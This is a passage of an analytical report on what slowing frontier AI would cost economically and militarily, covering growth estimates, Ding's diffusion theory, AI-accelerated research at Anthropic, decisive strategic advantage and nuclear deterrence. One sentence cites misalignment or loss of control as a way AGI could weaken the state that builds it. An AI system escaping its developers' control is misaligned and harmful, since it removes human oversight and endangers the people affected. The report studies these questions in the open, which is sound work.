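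| Spending per dollar of share wealth | Market falls by $3 trillion | Market falls by $12 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 cent | $30 billion (0.1% of consumption) | $120 billion (0.5%) |
| 2.7 cents | $81 billion (0.3%) | $324 billion (1.4%) |
| 5 cents | $150 billion (0.6%) | $600 billion (2.6%) |

Only the case in the table's bottom right-hand corner would cancel a year of consumption growth. A fall that large would probably also tighten credit and lower confidence, as Bigot and Espic warn, and the table's figures exclude both effects.

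### What forecasters expect in 2027

Capital Economics, a consultancy, also expects an AI pullback to slow American growth without causing a recession. EconoTimes' *Capital Economics Says AI Pullback Could Slow U.S. Growth Without Recession* (2026) reports that its chief economist, Neil Shearing, estimates a pullback would reduce growth by about 0.3 percentage points. His colleague Stephen Brown gives several reasons why the slowdown would be limited. Data centers take years to build, so developers would finish many already under construction. Much of the hardware is imported, so part of the loss would fall on the countries that make it. Technology companies have also hired few people they might now lay off. The forecast assumes that demand for AI services holds up, and Brown treats falling share prices as a separate risk.

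The large American banks are somewhat more nervous. According to 凤凰网's *华尔街集体预警* (2026), a Chinese report on their year-end outlooks, they expect American growth to fall from 2.6 percent in 2026 to between 1.9 and 2.5 percent in 2027, largely because the period of fastest growth in AI investment is ending. JPMorgan's economists compare the economy to a single-engine aircraft, where any worry about the engine is magnified, but they expect only a mild slowdown in AI spending. Bank of America warns that a collapse in that spending would hurt shares, consumption and jobs together and raise the risk of recession.

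Bank of America also explains why a collapse is possible even if each company behaves sensibly. 财联社's *美银2027年展望* (2026), a report on the bank's outlook, describes "rational over-investment", in which only a few firms may win but each has to invest as though it will be one of them. The bank estimates that AI-related investment has grown by about 26 percent a year in real terms since early 2025. That could mean the boom is bigger than anyone expected, or that companies have moved later spending forward and will stop sooner. The bank leaves an outright fall in investment out of its main forecast largely because it can't say when one would come, so the omission is a weak reason to rule one out.

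The Fed is still fighting inflation, and most of the banks' economists expect it to raise interest rates two or three more times within four months. If AI spending fell, the Fed could support the economy by canceling those increases or cutting rates. Cheaper borrowing would help housing and other industries that the boom has squeezed.

### What the data allow for China

China seems to have neither an official data series on AI investment nor a published counterpart to Furman's simulation, so only a rough comparison is possible. Van Nieuwerburgh puts the 2025 capital spending of five big American technology companies at just over $400 billion, or about 1.4 percent of US GDP. If Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent together spent one-tenth as much, which is Allison's ratio, their total would be about $40 billion, or 0.2 percent of China's GDP.

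The Chinese figure is certainly too low for the whole country, because it omits ByteDance, Huawei, the state telecom companies and local governments. Even if the true total were three times as large, it would be only 0.6 percent of GDP. But China may buy a larger share of its equipment at home than the US does. If half of that 0.6 percent went to Chinese suppliers, domestic production for AI would be 0.3 percent of GDP, close to the American figure after subtracting imports at Furman's rate. This is consistent with the available data, so China's output could be about as exposed as America's despite its smaller budgets.

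The difference in stock markets is much clearer. CSIS puts the combined value of Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi at $1.22 trillion in January 2026, about 6 percent of China's GDP. Based on CSIS's ratios, Nvidia alone was worth about $4.5 trillion, more than 15 percent of America's GDP. Beijing also props up its stock market directly, with lending facilities that help companies buy back their shares.

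It is harder to estimate how much Chinese households would cut their spending if AI shares fell. The effect depends on how much of their wealth is in shares, and this proportion varies widely between countries. Shares make up nearly 40 percent of household wealth in the United States but 15 percent in France, where Bigot and Espic find a weaker link between the stock market and consumption. CSIS observes that falling property values have made shares more attractive to Chinese savers, so their exposure may be growing from a low base.

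### How a chosen slowdown differs from a market collapse

All the estimates of a reversal are for an economy in which investors lose faith in AI or companies stop building. The usual cause would be demand too weak to cover the cost of the data centers. A government limit on training more capable models would not reduce demand for the existing ones.

Renting out the chips that run existing models is lucrative at recent prices. Carpinelli and colleagues estimate that a rack of advanced Nvidia chips costs about $4.5 million to install, including its share of the building and power supply, and rents for $6.6 million to $10.1 million a year. A fully used rack would pay for itself in about a year. Capital Economics' condition for avoiding a recession is firm demand for AI services, which is therefore more likely in a deliberate slowdown than in a collapse.

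Share prices are more vulnerable, since they depend partly on models nobody has built yet. If a slowdown erased the AI share gains but did not affect construction, Furman's results imply a loss of about 0.3 percent of GDP. If it also ended the extra construction, the loss would be about 0.6 percent. A policy that investors expected to be short and predictable might cause a smaller loss than either scenario.

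Cloud companies could even gain from a slower race, because they would have longer to earn money from their chips before having to replace them. Similarly, Bank of America thinks state limits on data centers could lower the risk of a later recession by keeping companies from building too much too soon. Nvidia would lose sales because cloud companies would replace their chips less often. The laboratories might also lose if cheaper competitors caught up with their best models and forced down prices.

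Debt makes a fall in expectations more dangerous than it would have been two years ago. Until late 2025, the big technology companies paid for nearly all their data centers from earnings. Since then, according to Liberty Street Economics, the New York Fed's research blog, their capital spending has exceeded their operating cash flow, and they have raised more than $100 billion in new debt. They have also signed leases worth hundreds of billions of dollars that will not appear on their balance sheets for years. Van Nieuwerburgh points out that many of these projects depend on a few tenants. If a slowdown left one of those tenants unable to pay rent, the lenders would take losses even if overall demand for AI held up.

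## Estimating how far future growth depends on better models

Because adoption can continue during a slowdown, a country would lose only the growth that needs models nobody has built yet. Economists rarely report that part separately, but a simple formula helps to find it in their estimates:

gain in output = s × a × c

Here s is the share of the economy's work, by value, that models can do; a is the share of that work firms use them for; and c is the fraction of the cost that using them saves. Adoption raises a, while better models raise s and often c.

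Suppose models can do 20 percent of a country's work, firms use them for a fifth of that work, and doing so cuts its cost by a quarter. The gain so far is 1 percent of output. If models never improved but in ten years firms used them for 60 percent of the work they can do, the gain would be 3 percent. If models instead improved over those ten years so that they could do 40 percent of all work and cut its cost by 30 percent, and firms used them for half of it, the gain would be 6 percent. Better models account for 3 of those 6 points. If those 3 points came evenly over the decade, a one-year pause in model progress would leave output about 0.3 percent lower in later years.

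These numbers are only illustrative. The real ones depend on how much of AI's value comes from adoption and on whether better models would add a little to growth or transform it.

### Ding's theory of how technology changes the balance of power

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, makes the fullest case for the importance of adoption. In *The Rise and Fall of Technological Leadership* (2024), he argues that power shifts through the spread of general-purpose technologies. The older, standard explanation is that a country rises by dominating innovation in a few leading sectors, which are new, fast-growing industries such as cotton textiles in the early nineteenth century. Ding says this explanation favors institutions that help a country monopolize innovation.

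A general-purpose technology is a fundamental advance with uses across most of the economy and plenty of room for improvement. It raises productivity only when other technologies and ways of working change to suit it. Ding's usual example is electricity, as in the ChinaTalk interview *Tech and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers*. Factories used to drive all their machines from one central steam engine through shafts and belts. Electricity raised productivity after owners had rearranged the factory floor to give each machine its own power and utilities could supply enough electricity. Such changes have often taken four or five decades.

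Because every firm has to redesign its own work, a country needs many competent engineers more than a few great inventors. Ding therefore looks at the average level of engineering skill, how well universities communicate with industry, and how quickly ideas reach small firms. These differ between countries even when everyone can read the same research papers. Ding's Senate testimony, *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI* (2023), cites an estimate that 93 percent of productivity growth in high-income countries comes from knowledge that originated abroad.

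The two theories imply very different costs for a slowdown.

| | Leading-sector theory | Ding's theory |
|---|---|---|
| Where most gains arise | A few new industries | Most of the economy |
| When they arrive | Soon after the breakthrough | Often decades later |
| What a country needs | Top inventors and dominant firms | Many engineers who can adapt the technology |
| Who gains most from AI | The country with the best models | The country whose ordinary firms use models best |
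| Cost to the leader of a one-year slowdown | High, because its lead is what it profits from | Low, because adoption continues |

### The historical cases

Ding attributes Britain's rise in the first industrial revolution to the gradual spread of iron machinery through the whole economy, which made British industry more productive than its French and Dutch rivals. Other accounts often center on cotton, which grew faster. In Ding's account, James Watt matters less than the thousands of mechanics and machinists who could build and repair the new machines.

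The United States overtook Britain in productivity during the second industrial revolution, from about 1870 to 1914. Leading-sector theorists treat Germany's success in chemicals as the basis of its challenge to Britain in this period. Ding attributes the American rise to interchangeable manufacturing, which means making parts uniform enough to fit any machine of the same model. American firms applied it to sewing machines, bicycles and many other products. Other countries had better research centers, but American land-grant universities trained mechanical engineers all over the country.

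Japan won large shares of the markets for consumer electronics and important chip components, and it was expected to become the next leading economic power. But its productivity stalled in the 1990s, after reaching about 90 percent of the American level. Ding argues that Japan fell behind in putting computers to use because only a few of its universities trained many software engineers. American universities built computer science departments faster, and the United States also drew on immigrant engineers.

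The American case is the best evidence for Ding, since the country that gained most did not have the strongest research. The British and Japanese cases are less decisive. Britain invented much of the machinery it spread, and the United States led in writing software as well as using it, so a leading-sector theorist could cite both cases as support. Ding also accepts that fiscal and monetary policy contributed to Japan's stall. With only three main cases, other causes, such as America's size and natural resources, are hard to rule out.

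Evidence against the theory would include a country with poorly trained engineers overtaking a rival by dominating one new industry, or productivity records showing that most of a rising power's gains came from a few sectors soon after a breakthrough. The theory could also fail because AI models, unlike electricity, might adapt themselves to each firm, so that a shortage of engineers would no longer hold a country back.

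Ding limits the argument to economic growth and told the Senate that a focus on innovation may be right for military power. The theory is also consistent with a large loss when a technology stops improving too early. Thomas Newcomen's steam engine of 1712 burned so much coal that people used it mainly to pump water out of mines. Mills adopted steam widely only after Watt and others had made engines more efficient and able to turn a wheel. A country that had frozen the design in 1750 would have gained little from another fifty years of adoption. The loss from slowing AI therefore depends partly on whether today's models are more like Newcomen's engine or Watt's.

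### How widely Americans and Chinese use AI

Adoption may decide who gains from AI, but the three surveys of AI use that CSIS compares disagree about whether China or the United States is ahead. The software company SAS and the research firm Coleman Parkes surveyed organizations and found more use of generative AI in China, although American organizations were slightly ahead in fully implementing it. McKinsey asked individuals about their own regular use and found almost no difference between the two countries. Microsoft estimated use among the working-age population and found the United States far ahead.

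The table adds Microsoft's updated figures and a count by the China Internet Network Information Center (CNNIC), a state body that surveys internet users.

| Source and period | Who counts as a user | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAS and Coleman Parkes, published July 2024 | Organizations using generative AI | 65% | 83% |
| McKinsey, published March 2025 | Respondents who regularly use AI for work | 57% (North America) | 56% (Greater China) |
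| CNNIC, June 2025 | Share of the whole population | n/a | 36.5% |
| Microsoft, first half of 2025 | People aged 15 to 64 | 26.3% | 15.4% |
| Microsoft, second half of 2025 | People aged 15 to 64 | 28.3% | 16.3% |
| Microsoft, first quarter of 2026 | People aged 15 to 64 | 31.3% | 16.4% |

The surveys conflict partly because they count different things. The SAS survey counts a company with 10,000 employees as a user if one department has a chatbot, while Microsoft's data counts each employee separately. The *AI Diffusion Technical Report* (2025), which describes Microsoft's method, similarly contrasts McKinsey's finding that 78 percent of companies used AI in at least one business function with a Pew finding that only 23 percent of American adults had used ChatGPT. The type of use also differed within McKinsey's near-tie. In Greater China, 25 percent of respondents used AI only for work and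 31 percent used it for both work and private purposes, compared with 15 and 42 percent in North America.

Microsoft has the only consistent series on AI use in both the United States and China, but its Chinese figures are probably the weakest part. According to THE Journal's *AI Adoption Surging, while Infrastructure and Language Gaps Persist* (2026), the estimates start from activity on more than a billion Windows devices, which Microsoft then adjusts for other kinds of device. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) adds that coverage is limited in parts of China. CNNIC counted 515 million Chinese users in June 2025, more than three times the number implied by Microsoft's figure for the same period. CNNIC uses a broader definition and includes children, but that is unlikely to explain the whole gap. If CNNIC is right, a larger share of people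 may already use AI in China than in the United States.

None of these surveys measures what people gain from using AI. Microsoft's data, for example, counts a student who asks for a poem the same as an engineer who uses AI to redesign a production line.

In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, set out an "AI+" policy that told ministries and local governments to bring AI into science, industry, consumer services, welfare, public administration and foreign cooperation. The policy's target is for AI devices and agents to reach more than 70 percent penetration by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030. According to CSIS, the approach rests on a belief that models made for particular commercial needs will bring returns sooner than frontier models, even if China's best models and chips lag. If the policy succeeded, China would depend less on frontier progress and would have more to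 gain from a period in which frontier models stopped improving while adoption continued.

Ding doubts that China is good at adoption. Ding's 2023 testimony splits the indicators in the 2020 Global Innovation Index, which ranks countries on science and technology, into measures of innovation and measures of the capacity to spread it. China's average rank was 13.8 for innovation and 47.2 for spreading it, while the American averages were 11.9 and 26.9. In 2018, Chinese firms used cloud computing, which most firms would need to run AI, at less than half the American rate. By one minimal standard, 29 Chinese universities were equipped to teach AI, compared with 159 American ones.

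Much of that evidence is out of date. In the same testimony, Ding said that Chinese language models were years behind, not months, and listed industrial robots among the technologies Chinese firms had been slow to adopt. Chinese models now trail by some months, and China has about five times as many factory robots as the United States. Skills and links between universities and firms change more slowly than language models or robot adoption, so Ding could still be right about them, but rankings from 2020 are too old to show whether that is the case.

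### How new models affect adoption

Adoption and frontier progress are also harder to separate than the formula suggests, because a better model can bring in people who had no use for the last one. In South Korea, the clearest example, the share of working-age people using AI rose from 25.9 percent in the first half of 2025 to 37.1 percent in early 2026, according to Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026). ChatGPT use there surged after the release of GPT-5, which was much better in Korean than earlier models. Over the same period, AI use grew by about a third in Japan, where models had also improved in the local language, and by about a fifth in the United States.

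Software shows a similar effect. The number of merged code changes associated with AI agents on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, rose from 83,000 in May 2025 to 2.3 million in March 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI released several stronger coding models during that period. The number of code changes doesn't directly measure output, and new national policies may explain part of the rise in Japan. But if GPT-5 had come a year later, many Koreans would probably have started using AI later too. A slowdown would therefore delay some adoption, especially where existing models are not quite good enough to be useful.

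### Estimates of ordinary growth

The IMF, in its *World Economic Outlook Update* (2026), estimates that AI could add between 0.1 and 0.8 percentage points a year to world growth over the medium term. The result depends on how fast people adopt AI and how far countries improve their readiness for it. The mechanism is roughly:

extra growth per year = P × Δa / T

P is the gain from full adoption, Δa is the share of that adoption that takes place, and T is the number of years it takes. If full adoption raised output by 8 percent, reaching it in ten years would add 0.8 percentage points a year. Getting only an eighth of the way in the same ten years would add 0.1 points a year.

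Task-based estimates try to work out P from the kinds of work that AI can do. They use the s × a × c formula from the start of this section. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), the economist Daron Acemoglu assumed that AI could affect 19.9 percent of work by value, that firms would find it profitable to use for 23 percent of that within ten years, and that it would cut costs there by 14.4 percent:

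0.199 × 0.23 × 0.144 = 0.0066

The result is a productivity gain of 0.66 percent over ten years, or less than 0.07 percentage points a year. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, in *AI and Growth* (2024), put other published values into the same formula and get results from 0.07 to 1.24 points a year, with a median of 0.68.

The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, estimated in September 2025 that AI would raise American GDP by 1.5 percent by 2035. It judged that AI could substantially affect about 40 percent of current output, twice Acemoglu's share, but expected firms to adopt it gradually. Alex Tamkin and Peter McCrory of Anthropic reached a much larger figure in *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025), estimating that Claude shortened the tasks in 100,000 conversations by about 80 percent. By their estimate, American labor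 productivity would grow by an extra 1.8 percentage points a year if firms everywhere adopted models of that generation within ten years. However, people choose to bring Claude the tasks it is good at, and the estimate leaves out the time they spend checking its work afterward.

| Estimate | Extra growth per year | Assumption that drives it |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | Under 0.07 points | Firms profitably use AI for less than 5% of work |
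| Penn Wharton | About 0.15 points to 2035 | AI affects 40% of output, but slowly |
| IMF | 0.1 to 0.8 points | Speed of adoption and readiness |
| Aghion and Bunel | 0.07 to 1.24 points | How much work AI affects and how much it saves |
| Tamkin and McCrory | 1.8 points | Large time savings and full adoption in ten years |

Acemoglu's lowest estimate and Tamkin and McCrory's high one are both for models that already exist. The two differ by more than twentyfold, and little of that gap arises because they measure productivity somewhat differently. So economists disagree enormously about the value of existing models, and a slowdown at the frontier would put little of the growth they estimate from these models at risk. A country that expects only ordinary gains from AI has more reason to worry about how fast it adopts AI than about when the next model arrives.

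### When AI does the research

The ordinary estimates treat AI as a tool that does a given list of tasks more cheaply. Growth could become many times faster if AI also did the research that produces better AI. A common way to model this starts with the growth rate of software quality:

g = L^λ / A^β

A is the quality of AI software, measured by how much useful work it gets from a given chip, and L is the amount of research labor. The exponent λ measures how much extra labor helps, and β how quickly new ideas become harder to find. With human researchers, L grows slowly and progress stays fairly steady. If models do the research on a fixed stock of chips, software that is twice as good can run twice as many researchers, so L grows in line with A. Leaving out constants, the equation becomes:

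g = A^(λ−β)

If λ is larger than β, each improvement makes the next one come faster, but if it is smaller, progress slows down again. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of the research group Forethought estimate that the ratio of λ to β is between 0.4 and 3.6, with a central value of 1.2. That range is consistent with either a runaway acceleration or none.

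The whole economy would grow explosively only if AI and robots could replace nearly all human labor; faster software alone would not be enough. Economists often write output as Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α), where K is machinery and buildings, L is now all labor, and A is the general level of technology. Today a country can't manufacture workers, so adding machines brings smaller and smaller gains. If it could build workers as well as machines, doubling its output would let it double both inputs, which would double output again. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu reviewed the case for this in *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023). By explosive they mean growth of some 20 to 30 percent a year, about ten times the normal rate in rich countries today. They found it plausible if AI can replace most human labor, but thought high confidence was unwarranted.

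Some evidence about the research step now comes from Anthropic. The company estimated in September 2026 that its model Claude led 26 percent of its AI research and development work, up from under 1 percent in February (Campbell 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). Anthropic's own models rated the work, and people still supervised it. The share also doesn't measure how much faster research goes. If that 26 percent took no time and the rest took as long as before, research would go only 1 / (1 − 0.26) = 1.35 times as fast.

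An outside estimate of the speedup is higher. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI. The estimated speedup ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks, and it fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, as METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

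If the factor of two is right, AI must be speeding up researchers by much more than that. Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) reasons that a model's capability depends on software improvements multiplied by training compute. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, software has to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double overall progress. Research also needs compute for experiments. If labor and experiments matter equally, software progress rises with the square root of labor. Speeding up software progress 2 to 3 times then takes 4 to 9 times as much effective labor. Cotra raises the estimate to around 10 times because ideas get harder to find. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12 times.

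The same arithmetic shows why a large gain in labor yields a much smaller gain in progress. A commenter on a post by METR's Thomas Kwa on the forum LessWrong considers researchers who spend half their time coding. If coding became instant but nothing else sped up, they could at most double their output. The Decoder reports that human review of code has already become the bottleneck at Anthropic. But that limit holds only until models can review code, and Lorica notes that METR found no obvious obstacle to further acceleration over the next year.

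### Whether physical industry would hold growth back

Automated research challenges the leading-sector view and Ding's in different ways. If each model helps to build the next, a lead of a few months in AI could grow instead of fading as rivals copied it, and the country with the best models would gain most. Ding can reply that hospitals and steelworks won't reorganize twice as fast just because a laboratory improves its models twice as fast. But the models might help with reorganization too. An agent that can write software for a small manufacturer does some of the work that, on Ding's account, requires a broad base of engineers. Agents can't as easily change who is legally responsible for a decision or persuade a manager to give up a department.

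Factories, mines and power plants are a harder obstacle to overcome. A chip plant takes several years to build, and a new mine often takes more than ten from discovery to first production. Suppose that work on a computer makes up 40 percent of the cost of everything an economy produces, and AI makes all of it free. Even if everyone moved into the remaining work and did it as well as before, output could rise only to 1 / 0.6, or 1.67 times its old level. Spread over twenty years, that would add about 2.6 percentage points to annual growth, which is more than any of the ordinary estimates but far from explosive.

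Robots would raise that ceiling, because they could do the physical work as well. Growth would then depend on how long industry takes to build a second copy of itself, including the mines and power plants that supply it. Output could grow by about 7 percent a year if that took ten years, and by about 15 percent if it took five. Long construction times therefore slow explosive growth without necessarily preventing it. They also favor China, which today has the factories to make robots.

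The cost of a slowdown depends heavily on which side of this disagreement is right. In the example at the start of this section, a one-year pause cost about 0.3 percent of output. If the economy would otherwise have grown by 15 percent that year instead of 2, the same pause would cost about 11 percent. Even if a government thought the chance of such growth was only one in ten, that scenario would account for about 80 percent of the expected loss. Most of what a country stands to lose from slower frontier progress may therefore lie in a future that its economists consider unlikely. AI would also be most powerful in that future, and the dangers that a slowdown is meant to reduce would be greatest.

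## Judging how far military strength depends on the best models

Some strategists believe that the first state with AGI or superintelligence would gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to impose its will on all other states and keep doing so. If they are right, a country that slows down and lets a rival get there first could lose its independence, which they consider a greater risk than forgone growth. Otherwise, slowing down would do less military harm, and the amount would vary by activity, since hacking depends on the newest model far more than shipbuilding does.

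### The claim and what it assumes

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known version of the argument in his June 2024 essay series Situational Awareness. His main comparison is with the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, yet the American-led coalition won the ground war in 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost at least 20,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner attributes the lopsided result to the coalition's lead of 20 to 30 years in military technology. He expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, so a lead of one to three years could be as decisive as the coalition's.

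The reasoning amounts to a simple formula:

equivalent lead = lead in calendar time × speedup of military technology

If military technology advances ten times as fast as usual, a two-year lead equals 20 years of ordinary progress. The United States leads China by roughly six months, which would equal only five years. For a six-month lead to equal 20 years, military technology would have to advance 40 times as fast as usual. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of "mere months" could be decisive, but only if AI research accelerates so sharply that systems go from human-level to far superhuman in that time.

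For the claim to hold, the leader has to stay ahead, turn its better models into usable force before others can respond, and be able to use that force against a country with nuclear weapons. AI that rapidly improved itself could make all three more likely by lengthening the lead, speeding up weapons design and helping to find hidden submarines. Because the conditions are linked in this way, if each has an even chance, the chance that all three hold is higher than the 12.5 percent it would be if they were independent.

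### Whether a lead lasts

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), the law professor Abiri reports that performance gaps between American and Chinese systems fell from nine to two percent in thirteen months, and concludes that AI capabilities spread too quickly for a burst of speed to give a lasting advantage. These figures are old, however, and the time gap, which has averaged about seven months, may now be widening. Models with similar scores can also differ greatly in military value. Two models may do almost equally well on everyday questions even though only one can break into a well-defended network.

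Theft is a more serious threat to a lead. Aschenbrenner thought security at American laboratories was so poor that China could easily steal their key algorithms, or even a finished model that could do AI research. He treated this as a reason to secure the laboratories. CNAS recommends that the United States prepare to steal or reverse engineer AGI if China builds it first, and China could presumably prepare to do the same to the United States.

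Whoever stole a model would still need chips to run it. If the leader had ten times as many chips, it could run ten times as many copies of the same model, which would matter a lot if those copies were doing research. An advantage in compute could therefore outlast an advantage in models. But a lead of a few months in models is unlikely to last unless the leader protects them much better than Aschenbrenner thought it did in 2024, or AI research accelerates so fast that a stolen model is soon obsolete.

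### From a better model to usable force

New military capabilities are only one of five ways CNAS thinks AGI could shift power. Faster growth could pay for larger forces, but only after some years. Influence over information could help a state get its way without fighting. Misalignment or loss of control could weaken the state that built the AGI, and domestic political effects could help or hurt it. CNAS also warns that a state with AGI might sometimes be unable to turn it into power.

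The decisive-advantage claim is about a period when one state has AGI and the other doesn't. CNAS treats this as the third of four phases: both states are pursuing AGI, one is close to it, one has it, and both have it. But these phases may not be distinct if AGI arrives gradually or nobody can observe its arrival. In that case, the leader might not know it had an advantage to use.

In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon explains why better AI models take time to add to military strength. A model might produce a very good design for a drone swarm, but someone would still have to build the factories, make thousands of small decisions about production, and train units to use the drones. People and organizations disagree about such decisions, and a better design doesn't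 settle their disagreements. Fearon suspects that the greatest military gains will go to countries that can use AI to reorganize their defense industries, an ability that probably depends more on government and society than on the model.

A rival that builds faster can cancel a lead in design:

head start in the field = lead in models + rival's building time − leader's building time

Suppose the United States gets a new weapon design six months before China but needs 60 months to put it into service, while China needs 48. China would then have the weapon six months before the United States (6 + 48 − 60 = −6). China's advantage in shipbuilding and manufacturing makes this a realistic possibility for large weapons. Ferguson (2026) points out in *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race* that American forces also rely on expensive crewed ships and aircraft, and on missiles that cost millions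 of dollars each and that factories make only in the hundreds or thousands a year. He also considers the United States far behind China in drones.

The best argument that AI could make modern weapons much cheaper is that much of their cost comes from desk work. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) examines the accounts of two American rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly. Research and development makes up 28 to 48 percent of their spending, and administration another 21 to 22 percent. The other 31 to 51 percent is the direct cost of what they sell, including materials, technicians and production engineers. Pimpale predicts that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware by a factor of ten, even without better robots.

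His figures support a smaller saving better than a tenfold one. If AI made all the research and administration free, total cost would fall to between a third and a half of its present level. To reach a tenth, direct costs would also have to fall by roughly two-thirds to four-fifths. Some direct costs might fall that far, because suppliers' prices include desk work too. A star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is pointing, can cost more than $100,000 although its parts may cost only a few thousand. But a tenfold saving requires nearly every supplier to automate and pass on the savings. The forecast is also for the next decade, so it gives little reason to expect much new hardware from a six-month lead today.

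### Whether nuclear deterrence would fail

Even a state with far better conventional forces can't safely invade a country that could destroy several of its cities in return. Fearon gives the example of North Korea, which has a tiny economy and less than half of South Korea's population. Its nuclear weapons still make it quite secure against invasion. To invade such a country safely, a state with AGI would need either to destroy all of the country's nuclear weapons in one strike or to stop nearly all of those that survived.

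A disarming strike has to succeed against submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and silos at almost the same moment. If an enemy has 200 such targets and the attacker has an independent 99 percent chance of destroying each, the probability of destroying them all is 0.99^200, or about 13 percent. At 99.9 percent per target, the probability rises to 82 percent, which still leaves nearly a one-in-five risk of retaliation. Nobody could test such an attack beforehand, so Fearon doubts that even AGI could reliably estimate the odds.

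Missile defense would have to stop any missiles that survived, and today's is very weak. *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, a longer version of Pimpale's argument, says the United States has only 44 interceptors, each with a 55 percent chance of hitting its target. If it fired four at each incoming missile, it could engage 11 missiles and would have about a 63 percent chance of stopping them all.

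Pimpale argues that the obstacle is cost, not physics. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the defender can't afford to keep up. If AI cuts the price of an interceptor to $100,000 while the rival's missiles still cost $1 million, defense becomes cheaper than attack. The leader could also afford fleets of satellites that detect submarines by radar or laser, and underwater drones to follow them. OpenAI describes a hypothetical world in which undersea sensing advances ten times as fast from 2030, making a century of progress by 2040, before the last of America's twelve planned Columbia-class missile submarines goes on its first deployment.

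Fearon answers that the weaker side has many cheap ways to respond. If each $1 million missile released ten decoys that looked like its warhead, the defense would need at least 11 interceptors per missile, costing $1.1 million, and would lose its price advantage. Interceptors in orbit might hit missiles before they released any decoys, but Pimpale envisages about 100,000 of these interceptors, and a rival would see them being launched. A state that no longer trusted its missiles could hide submarines in large lakes or smuggle small bombs into the enemy's country. Russia is already developing a nuclear-powered torpedo that missile defenses couldn't stop.

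Fearon's argument is more convincing for the next several years. The systems Pimpale describes would take years to build, and a rival that noticed them could add decoys or hidden weapons in the meantime. Pimpale's case is stronger over a decade or more, if one side's costs keep falling and the other's don't. He also argues that a state thought capable of disarming its rivals would have enormous bargaining power without attacking. But the weaker state could still raise the risk of nuclear war over something it cared about more, and the stronger state might back down rather than accept a modest risk of losing a city.

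Nuclear weapons offer much less protection to allies and disputed territory. Drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh, and Fearon thinks the first country to use AGI well on the battlefield might win similar local victories. In his view, better targeting might help China disable American forces in the Western Pacific at the start of an attack on Taiwan. An AI lead far short of decisive could still determine who wins a limited war.

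### Which military functions need the newest model

Heitzenrater, Frelinger and colleagues (2026) divide AI's possible effects on warfare into four contests: quantity against quality, hiding against finding, centralized against decentralized command, and cyber offense against cyber defense. The newest model matters most in the cyber contest and least where the outcome depends on quantity. The table below ranks military functions by how much they depend on the newest model.

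| Function | Need for the newest model | Value of a six-month lead | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber operations | High | Possibly large if a war starts during those months | Software repairs and isolated networks |
| Intelligence analysis and planning | Moderate | Faster and somewhat better decisions | Sensors, secret data and slow adoption |
| Targeting and drones | Low to moderate | Better use of weapons already in stock | Numbers of drones and missiles |
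| Ships and munitions | Low | Slightly better designs, years later | Shipyards, factories and workers |
| Nuclear forces | Very low | Almost nothing for many years | Long building programs and existing arsenals |

The best models matter first in cyber operations, because a model can do much of the work itself without anything having to be manufactured. Epoch AI's June 2026 review examined the public evidence on Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted to selected organizations because of its hacking ability. The review found that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend at turning software flaws into working attacks. It was less clear that the model was much more useful in practice for finding flaws. The average gap between American and Chinese models is also seven months, so this one release advanced the frontier in that skill by about as much.

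An attacker with such a model could enter a rival's networks and leave hidden access that remained useful after the rival had caught up. A defender could use the same months to repair its own software first, which was the purpose of giving Mythos Preview to selected organizations. Which side gains more depends on how quickly each installs repairs, and hospitals or power companies often take longer than six months. Military networks with no outside connection are harder to reach, and Fearon expects any damage to nuclear command systems to be temporary. But he thinks a country that could disable an enemy's communications while protecting its own could greatly strengthen its conventional forces for a short time. A cyber lead is therefore most useful to a country that goes to war before the lead ends.

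In intelligence and planning, the age of the model a military uses matters more than the age of its country's best one. Suppose the leading country's armed forces take 12 months to approve a new model for secret networks, while a rival that is six months behind takes three. The leader's officers would then use models 12 months behind the frontier, while the rival's would use models equivalent to those nine months behind. Slow approval could therefore erase the leader's whole advantage. Intelligence also depends on sensors, since even the best model can't help an analyst find a submarine that no sensor has detected.

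Drones need software that can find a target and fly through jamming, but it has to run on a small, cheap chip. Once the software works, another thousand drones will usually help more than another six months of model progress. Ships, shells and nuclear weapons depend even more on industry and time. A six-month slowdown in AI progress would hardly change either country's fleet in 2030, though a much longer one could delay the design of the next fleet.

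### How outcomes vary with who controls development

The decisive-advantage claim concerns a state far ahead of all others. *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2025), a study from the research organization RAND, compares that situation with others in eight scenarios. The researchers drew on 26 interviews and chose scenarios for their potential impact rather than their likelihood.

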